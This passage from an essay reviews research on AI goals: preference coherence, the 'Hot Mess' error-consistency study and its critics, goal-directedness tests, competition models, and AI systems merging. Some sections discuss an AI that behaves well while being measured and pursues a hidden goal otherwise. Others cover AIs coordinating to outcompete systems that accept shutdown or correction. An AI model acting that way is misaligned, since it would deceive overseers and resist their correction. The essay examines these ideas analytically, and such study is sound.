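The test can also be too easy, because a model that ignores the ladder altogether, like Model C, still passes. Ignoring the ladder may be reasonable, since even an excellent generator might not be worth giving up a holiday, but it means that a high score doesn't always show sensitivity to what is being improved. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the flattest average results of any model. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score but reduced the proportion of rows with a clear upward trend, so some of the increase may come from flatter rows.

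Reasoning was also less helpful outside the GPT-5.4 family. It raised Opus 4.6's score by only 4 points, and GLM-4.5's score fell with reasoning from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The evidence about size is limited too, because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training might itself make the small models more coherent.

Their results may be compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can rank a fixed set of outcomes without circular preferences and still put new versions of those outcomes in the wrong place in the ranking. Coherence could also rise quickly as very weak models improve and then level off, in which case a study of mostly capable models would find little trend.

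Each ladder changes only one feature, so the test doesn't show how a model trades one value against another. But the models responded to nearly all the ladders, which covered 12 subjects from personal finances to the treatment of AI systems, whereas the apple agent would ignore a ladder about debt or religious freedom. This hints at broad goals, unless the models value all these things for the sake of something else, such as human welfare.

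### Do these preferences guide behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows some agreement between two ways of asking about preferences, but it doesn't show that a model would act to save the painting it named.

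Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to choices made by seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. So the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models. The trivial kind of coherence that Shah described would not be enough to predict new choices.

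The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. In each pair of prompts, one outcome ranked high in the model's preferences and the other ranked low. AI judges that didn't know about the promises preferred the work for the high-ranking outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

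The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers urged the models to try hard. The models also responded to what the sponsor would do, because their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, but their ranking of outcomes didn't act as an incentive.

The preferences may still matter in some settings. A human translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility function may therefore describe a model's judgements better than its goals.

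### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and four models each answer it four times.

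| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last model is almost perfect but has the highest possible error-incoherence, because the measure reflects only the kind of mistakes a model makes, not their number or size.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities.

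Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the rise. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument may make more of the answers look plausible than a short one, which would be a property of the questions, not the models. A student who writes one line about an exam question might consider only the obvious answer, while one who writes a page could convince herself of any of the four options.

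Longer reasoning may not be harmful in itself. A bigger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more. If the second model in the table averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 while its bias stayed the same, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is less useful for an AI agent that can't undo its actions and try again.

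The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so the networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

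The study also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, first published in 2023. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the second group.

### Do inconsistent mistakes show inconsistent goals?

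The study's critics mainly object that a model can make inconsistent mistakes while pursuing a consistent goal. A chess player who always wants to win may blunder in a different way every game, so her errors would be almost entirely variance even though her goal stays the same. Consistent errors don't imply a goal either, since a broken calculator that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero but no goal.

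RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, adding that a powerful AI could have very little bias and slightly more variance, and still defeat humanity. A commenter on the essay points out that inconsistency can be the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a writer may want an AI model to suggest something different each time.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of a blog post about the work but defended the research. He argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would appear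 as bias.

This is true if the AI acts on its goal during the test. RobertM is concerned about an AI that behaves well and makes only ordinary mistakes while researchers are measuring it. To detect such an AI, researchers would have to test it in situations where it thought it could safely pursue its real goal.

The results may still be weak evidence about goals. Another commenter argued that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong aim should usually fail in the same direction, because it would know how to get what it wanted. Mostly erratic failures in capable models would count somewhat against this picture. But exam questions give a model little chance to pursue any aim except answering correctly. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, consistent errors could dominate as the model improves.

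RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM thinks errors in most of the experiments became more consistent or stayed the same as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three main settings, the survey and the small networks trained to imitate a program, show a clear relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. For language models, the pattern depends on the difficulty of the question.

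Error-incoherence doesn't measure breadth either. Suppose researchers want an agent to bring them books. An apple agent that always fetches apples and a price-list agent that always fetches blankets would both have an error-incoherence of zero. An agent that valued apples and blankets and fetched whichever it had fewer of would score higher, although it might be perfectly coherent. Broad goals can therefore look like erratic errors to someone who expects one result.

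The survey may accidentally come closer to measuring breadth. Respondents judged, among other things, how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function. A commenter on RobertM's essay suggested that this wording makes people think of something with one well-defined aim, so they rank a thermostat as more coherent than Google. The survey may mostly show that people find the goals of intelligent entities harder to summarise, which is a judgement about legibility and breadth as well as coherence.

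### How strongly does a model pursue a goal?

Other researchers measure goal-directedness, which is how strongly an agent's behaviour is aimed at a goal. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, so its success rate alone doesn't measure goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore first tests a model on the parts of a task. For example, if a model can take accurate measurements but stops after one, when taking more would improve its estimate, it isn't fully using its ability to achieve its goal.

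This measures how hard a model works towards a goal researchers give it. A single-minded model and one with many values could both get the highest score.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a second goal in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as it found its way across small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

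In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. An agent that cared only about reaching the goal would have no reason to prefer that route, so the result could reflect a minor preference that almost never affects anything else, like a low priority in a ranked list. It could also reflect a mistaken belief that the key might be useful, or a habit learned from texts in which keys usually open something.

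To help distinguish such explanations, the researchers trained a second program to recover, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of where the model seemed to represent itself and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some moves that seem aimed at a different goal may therefore be sensible attempts to reach the right goal with a wrong map.

### Can anyone count an agent's goals?

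Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. The definition resembles Fernandez's test of whether a system has a goal.

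One of their examples is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If it would also run to an olive, an observer could say that it has two goals, cheese and olives, or one, food. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Which goals an observer attributes to the mouse or the player, and how many, depends partly on how finely the observer describes goals.

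Another difficulty is that a goal may make no difference to what an agent does. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may wander in the same way as a mouse that wants nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well an observer's model fits an agent, not how much of some property the agent has.

This is a serious problem for claims that a model has exactly twelve values, but it matters less for comparisons. Two people may disagree about whether cheese and olives are one goal or two, but if a mouse that used to run to both now runs only to cheese, they can agree that it responds to fewer things. Researchers could likewise use one fixed list of features for every model and check how many affected its choices. A different list might give a different answer, but they could test for that.

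### Tracking values during training

*Value Drifts* (2025) describes a way to measure how much and how quickly a model's stance on a topic changes during training, by comparing saved copies of the model. But a model's stance on immigration, for example, could change without its goals becoming broader or narrower.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to narrowing. They trained three open models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied the share of answers from one group from 0 to 100 per cent, then tested the models on reworded versions of the questions.

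The models exaggerated whatever imbalance was in the data. If 70 per cent of the answers in training were Democratic, a model might side with Democrats on 85 per cent of the questions. The effect was smaller when models reasoned before answering, or when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Further training on example answers split equally between the groups restored the balance, however one-sided the model had become. But an equal split left strong preferences almost unchanged when the method was DPO, which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers.

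Training can therefore make minority opinions rarer in a model's output without necessarily narrowing its values. A model that always favors the Democratic position on taxes may still value fairness, growth and freedom, but weigh them differently from a model that favors the Republican position.

A more direct test would be to give the ladders from Ajayi and colleagues to copies of one model saved throughout its training. If fewer ladders affected the model's choices as training went on, its goals might have narrowed, unless it had only become more certain about the comparisons. The researchers would also need cases that separated values that normally go together. A model whose only remaining goal was welfare would still choose better schools, because education usually makes people better off. Its choices would show the narrowing only if the education on offer made no one better off.

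## Do agents with simple goals win when they compete?

Even if training leaves AI systems with many values, competition between them could favour the ones with simple goals. An agent that cares about only one thing might grow faster than its rivals or find allies more easily. But nearly every agent needs the same resources whatever its final goal, so that goal might not affect how well it competes.

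*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the idea that an agent's final goals don't affect how well it can compete for influence. The paper considers a future in which people, helped by AI, compete with AI systems that don't share human values. It assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of about the same size could use a similar one to gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence includes money, computing power and anything else that people can later use for whatever they like.

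Suppose the apple agent and the price-list agent from the first section each own half of a new continent. The apple agent builds ports and power stations, because a rich continent can grow more apples later. The price-list agent can build the same things. They act differently only at the end, when the apple agent turns its wealth into apples and the price-list agent buys whichever of its five goods gives the most value. Even the undecided agent could keep up, since it can collect resources first and decide how to use them later.

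The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. For competition over influence, Christiano relied instead on Jessica Taylor's work on games that divide a fixed total, where a coalition can get a share roughly in proportion to its size. Her theorems cover only special cases, and in reality the total isn't fixed, because competitors can destroy things or threaten to.

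Christiano offered the assumption as a rough approximation and listed eleven ways it could fail. In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested the assumption was really a goal, because the practical question is whether people can make it true.

### Goals that are easy to check

Some of Christiano's exceptions favour simple goals. It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals people can check, and easier for a large group to coordinate around a simple goal.

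Developers can score a money-making AI by its bank balance, but they have no comparable score for an AI meant to help people live well. If the money-making systems improve faster, people who want only money could pull ahead. One reply is that everyone else can use money-making systems too and spend the profits on living well. Christiano suggests something like this when he imagines telling an AI to make money and keep him in control of the company and its profits.

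But the bank balance doesn't show whether he is still in control. If the company's affairs become too complicated for him to follow, he may own it without controlling it. An AI that wants the money for itself doesn't have this problem. Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies they don't understand, and thought that an AI that respected its users' mistakes would lose to one that didn't. Christiano replied that the AI would learn which resources are useful from an even smarter AI, so it wouldn't be limited to what its users could work out. They exchanged several more comments without settling the matter.

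The advantage here comes from legibility rather than narrowness, so agents with broad goals are at a disadvantage only when those goals include things that are hard to measure, as they often do.

A group can coordinate around a simple aim even if its members have complex goals. The campaigners who won votes for women disagreed about religion, war and much else, but they needed to agree only on that one demand, and each could keep her other values.

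The evidence for these advantages is indirect. Experiments with students and factory workers show that clear targets and bonuses can raise measured output, but they don't show that groups with checkable goals end up with more power than other groups.

### Agents that want only to grow

Strategy stealing works best for agents that can wait until the competition is over before using their resources for what they value. People can't wait that long because they have to eat, and they want to raise children and listen to music in the meantime.

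Suppose two agents start with $100 each and earn 5 per cent on their wealth in every period. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on things it values, so its wealth grows by only 4.5 per cent. After *t* periods, the first agent's wealth divided by the second's is

lead = (1.05 / 1.045)ᵗ.

| Periods | Lead of the agent that reinvests everything | Other agent's share of their total wealth |
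|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 500 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 118 | 0.8% |

After 200 periods, the agent that spends has about 6,700 times as much as it started with. Its falling share matters only if both agents want something in limited supply, such as land, or if the richer agent can take what the poorer one has.

The number of things an agent values doesn't affect the result either. An apple agent that spent a tenth of its income on apples would fall behind just as quickly, while a price-list agent that reinvested everything would keep up.

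Christiano argues that people who care partly about the present will fall behind only once. The agent could set aside $10 at the start for things it wants now and let the other $90 grow at 5 per cent. Its rival's wealth would then stay at 1.11 times the value of the $90 investment, and the $10 would pay out 50 cents a period indefinitely, a tenth of the agent's original income. An agent keeps falling behind only if its spending grows with its wealth, as when a person always wants a home in keeping with her fortune rather than just a comfortable one. Dai still thought Christiano's answer "too glib", because even a single loss could be serious if people would decide, after more thought, that they should have cared much more about the long term.

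In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered an extreme kind of competitor, which he called "locust-like". These agents want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reached a new galaxy would want to keep most of it for making paperclips, but a locust-like agent might burn it all to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner.

Ordinary competitors can often agree to avoid waste. If a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are burning galaxies only to keep up with each other, both would gain from a treaty to slow down, provided they could enforce it. A locust-like agent would gain nothing from this treaty, because burning galaxies is its goal. Similarly, an agent that likes building weapons would gain nothing from agreeing to slow an arms race. A locust-like agent might still agree to avoid a war that would slow its growth, but it has no reason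 to accept slower growth in exchange for anything else.

Locust-like agents have an advantage because they want exactly what the competition rewards, not because their goals are simple. The paperclip maximiser's goal is just as simple, but it falls behind as soon as it starts turning resources into paperclips.

Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to test the assumption against an opponent designed to defeat it, since no agent could be equally competitive with every imaginable rival. But he worries that competition might produce such rivals by itself, if agents that come to value growth for its own sake do a little better each time. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes a similar fear, held by the blogger Scott Alexander, that AI systems can copy themselves so quickly that they might compete until they lose every value that doesn't help them spread.

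How much locust-like agents could win depends on whether it is easier to attack or defend. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can protect it with a small part of its resources, locust-like agents will get only what nobody has claimed. One reader of Carlsmith's argument put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, but other readers questioned the estimate, and there is no data on war between galaxies. Carlsmith's remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful, but this also frightens him because any authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny.

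He also lists disadvantages unrelated to locusts. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, may need to protect frail humans, or may stop to think while its rivals rush ahead. Agents with many values probably have more reasons to reject a winning strategy. But a narrow agent can have scruples too, and an agent with settled exchange rates between its values will reject only the strategies that lose more of what it values than they gain.

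### What markets select for

Economists have studied a version of this question by asking whether markets weed out people who make bad decisions. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) analysed economies with complete markets, where people can buy a claim on any possible future, such as a dollar they receive only if it rains on Tuesday. They proved that whether a consumer's spending shrinks to nothing in the long run depends on how much she values the future compared with the present and how accurate her beliefs are. How much she enjoys each extra dollar of spending, and so how much she dislikes risk, makes no difference.

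Suppose two investors keep betting with each other on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One of them knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each splits her wealth between heads and tails according to how likely she thinks they are. Every head multiplies the informed investor's wealth, relative to her rival's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they start equal, then after 60 heads and 40 tails she has

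1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

times as much as her rival.

Impatience can outweigh this advantage. If the informed investor spends 4 per cent of her wealth after each toss and her rival spends 1 per cent, the rival ends up 2.9 times as rich despite being wrong about the coin. If she spends only 2 per cent, she ends up 2.7 times as rich as her rival. The agent that spent a tenth of its income fell behind for the same reason as the investor who spends 4 per cent.

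This result does not favour an investor who buys only apples over one who buys five different goods, as long as they are equally patient and well informed. Among people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the market does favour those who consider a smaller range of possibilities, provided the truth is one of them. But this is an advantage of simple beliefs, which an agent with fifty values can also hold.

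Real markets are incomplete. For example, a musician can't buy insurance against her style going out of fashion. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets their conclusions can fail, and what people want can affect whether they survive. Their separate work on asset prices shows that even in complete markets, traders who meet the survival conditions from earlier studies may still disappear. So the theorems give no general reason to expect narrow goals to win, but they can't rule it out in real markets.

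### Does it help if rivals can see your goal?

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that more profitable firms drive out the rest, so competition leaves only firms that behave as if they were maximising profit, even if nobody in them is trying to. If this were always true, the narrowest commercial goal would win. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that the argument can fail when competitors can see each other's goals.

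Suppose Ana and Ben own the only two bakeries in a town. Their ingredients are free, and each batch of bread sells for $12 minus $1 for every batch they make in total. If both want only money, each makes four batches and earns $16. Now suppose Ana also loves baking, so each batch she makes is worth $3 to her on top of its price.

| | Ana's batches | Ben's batches | Price | Ana earns | Ben earns |
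|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only money | 4 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| Ana loves baking and Ben knows | 6 | 3 | $3 | $18 | $9 |
| Ana loves baking and Ben doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | $2.50 | $13.75 | $10 |
| Both love baking and both know | 5 | 5 | $2 | $10 | $10 |

When Ben knows that Ana loves baking, he expects her to make a lot of bread, so he makes less to keep the price from collapsing. Ana then earns more than she did when she wanted only money. If Ben doesn't know, he makes as much as before, and her love of baking costs her $2.25.

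A player's goal can differ from her real payoff in many ways, including altruism, spite, overconfidence and concern for status. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of a certain kind, some amount of almost any such difference, positive or negative, will benefit her if the other players can see it.

The proof compares the loss from a small departure from pure profit-seeking with the gain. Suppose Ana's love of baking is worth only 30 cents a batch to her, so she makes 4.2 batches instead of 4. If Ben went on making 4, she would lose just 4 cents, because a slight change from the most profitable amount reduces profit very little. But Ben responds by making 3.9 batches, which raises the price by 10 cents and earns Ana another 42 cents. As the departure gets smaller, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so some small departure always increases her profit unless Ben's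 response happens to make no difference to her.

The researchers then imagine large populations in which people with higher payoffs become more common, because they have more children, attract more imitators or do a larger share of the business. They prove that such a population will almost never come to consist entirely of people who care only about their payoffs. People may not be better off for this. If Ben also comes to love baking, both bakers earn less than when they wanted only money.

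The theorem applies to games where people can adjust their choices by small amounts, such as how much bread to make, but not to choices between a few fixed options. Ana herself doesn't need to value anything except money. She could hire a manager who loves baking and let Ben find out. The researchers prove that hiring someone with different preferences is nearly always useful in these games.

If nobody can see anyone's preferences, the result reverses. Several other groups of economists have shown that people who care only about their payoffs can then compete successfully, since an unusual preference can't change how anyone else behaves. Heifetz and colleagues give an intermediate example in which players see each other's preferences with some random error, and preferences other than payoff maximisation still survive.

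In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied games with a few fixed options, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people who cooperate earn $3 each, two who defect earn $1 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator earns $4 and leaves the other with nothing. A few newcomers join a population where everyone defects. They prefer to cooperate, but only with people they know share that preference. If two people can see each other's preferences in one meeting out of a hundred, newcomers average $1.02 when they meet each other and $1 when they meet anyone else. They earn slightly more than the defectors, so they can spread.

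Seeing other people's goals can change the outcome even if it happens rarely, as long as people see them accurately. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that an unreliable signal doesn't have this effect, however often people get it. If newcomers make up 1 per cent of the population and a signal identifies people correctly 51 per cent of the time, somebody who looks like a newcomer has only a 1.04 per cent chance of being one, so cooperating with her would be foolish.

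In these models, legibility helps agents that care about more than their own payoff. Ana's love of baking and the newcomers' willingness to cooperate help them only when others can see these traits. An agent whose goals nobody can read does better to care only about its payoff. This is nearly the opposite of a trade-off between legibility and breadth. However, some departures from payoff maximisation, such as overconfidence, don't make a goal broader. Ben also has to notice only one extra value, and if Ana had fifty, he might not be able to work out how much bread she would make.

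These are mathematical results, and nobody has shown that real bakers earn more because they love baking. A real person in Ben's position could also respond in ways the model leaves out, such as opening a café.

### Could agents combine their goals?

Another advantage of having an explicit goal might be that an agent could merge with others. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and worry about what the other is hiding. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but still have to supervise managers and staff who have their own interests.

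Two AI systems might be able to merge without supervision by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it everything they own. They would have to check that it had the agreed goal only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what an existing AI is really trying to do. If merging is this easy, a whole society of AI systems might combine into one.

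*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) argues that AI systems that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would weaken the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live safely among powerful AI systems if the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the more obedient system at a disadvantage.

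Merging rewards goals that are explicit, but it makes them broader. If the apple agent and the price-list agent merged with equal weights, the new agent would maximise

apples + loaves + 1.5 × candles + 4 × books + 10 × blankets.

The merged agent would value all five goods, and every further merger could add more. If agents that merge defeat agents that don't, the winner's goal will be easy to write down but may include many things. A simple goal might still be easier to verify during the merger because there is less to check.

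Dai soon found problems with the idea. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to be paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent to be staples. Neither gets any value from a smaller share, so they can't compromise by splitting the universe. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90 per cent chance of achieving the paperclip goal or an 85 per cent chance of achieving the staple goal, depending on which it pursued. If it gave the two goals equal weight, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it will refuse to merge.

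Tossing a coin would be fairer. Each AI would then have a more than 40 per cent chance of getting what it wants, which might be much better than fighting. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and here the toss would score 87.5 per cent while paperclips score 90. The two AIs could adjust the weights until both goals had exactly the same score and let a coin break the tie, but even a tiny discovery about how to make staples would make the scores unequal again. They might do better to build an AI that never maximises expected utility, or that starts doing so only after it has tossed the coin.

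Differences in belief can also discourage agents from merging. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to each of them, and the contents are worth 3. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Separately, each would try its own, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. Trying one would then be worth only 1.35, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone, and both AIs would expect to lose by merging.

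A more basic objection is that AI systems may not have utility functions that anyone can extract and average. Today's systems are neural networks, and any values they have may be spread throughout the network. Dai answered that systems whose values could be separated out would outcompete the others because they could merge. This might be true eventually, but nobody has merged two AI systems in this way. The utility functions that researchers have fitted to current models predict which outcomes the models choose but not how hard they work to achieve them, so averaging two of these functions might not produce a system that pursued either goal.

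### When it helps to be hard to read

Cosimo de' Medici, a banker who dominated Florence from 1434 until his death in 1464, gained power while keeping his aims unclear. He seldom held high office or spoke in public. A bookseller who knew him wrote that his answers were short and could often be taken in two ways.

In a 1993 study of Cosimo de' Medici's rise, the political scientists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell used records of marriages, business partnerships and other ties to map the relationships among Florence's leading families. The Medici had marriage ties with some old patrician families and business ties with newer ones. The two groups had little contact with each other and were connected mainly through the Medici. Each could believe that Cosimo was on its side. If he had announced a programme, he would probably have disappointed one of them.

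Cosimo de' Medici's opponents were much more closely connected with each other than his supporters were, but no single family was at the centre. They had him exiled from Florence in 1433. When their leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, called them to arms the following year, some important allies hesitated or went home. The Medici's supporters turned out, and Cosimo came back to run the city.

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style "robust action". He made moves that served several purposes and kept his options open, while his rivals committed themselves to plans he could anticipate. A clear goal would have made him easier to predict. Padgett and Ansell compare this style to skilled chess, in which a player tries to force her opponent into a predictable line of play while avoiding one herself.

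In the bakery, by contrast, Ana gained from being predictable because Ben's best response to her plan was to make less bread. But Albizzi's best response to a plan of Cosimo's would have been to block it. Being readable therefore helps an agent when others will respond by cooperating or getting out of its way, and harms it when they will respond by blocking it.

Padgett and Ansell's evidence comes from real families, while the arguments about growth, markets, visible preferences and merging rest almost entirely on models. But it is one case, and they chose it because Cosimo won. Many evasive politicians have failed, and he might have won with clearer aims, given his money and his place in the network. Padgett and Ansell emphasise the network, without which ambiguity would have achieved little. They also doubt that he had a master plan to hide. If they are right, his goal was vague as well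 as illegible, and we can't tell from the family records whether he wanted many things or only power.
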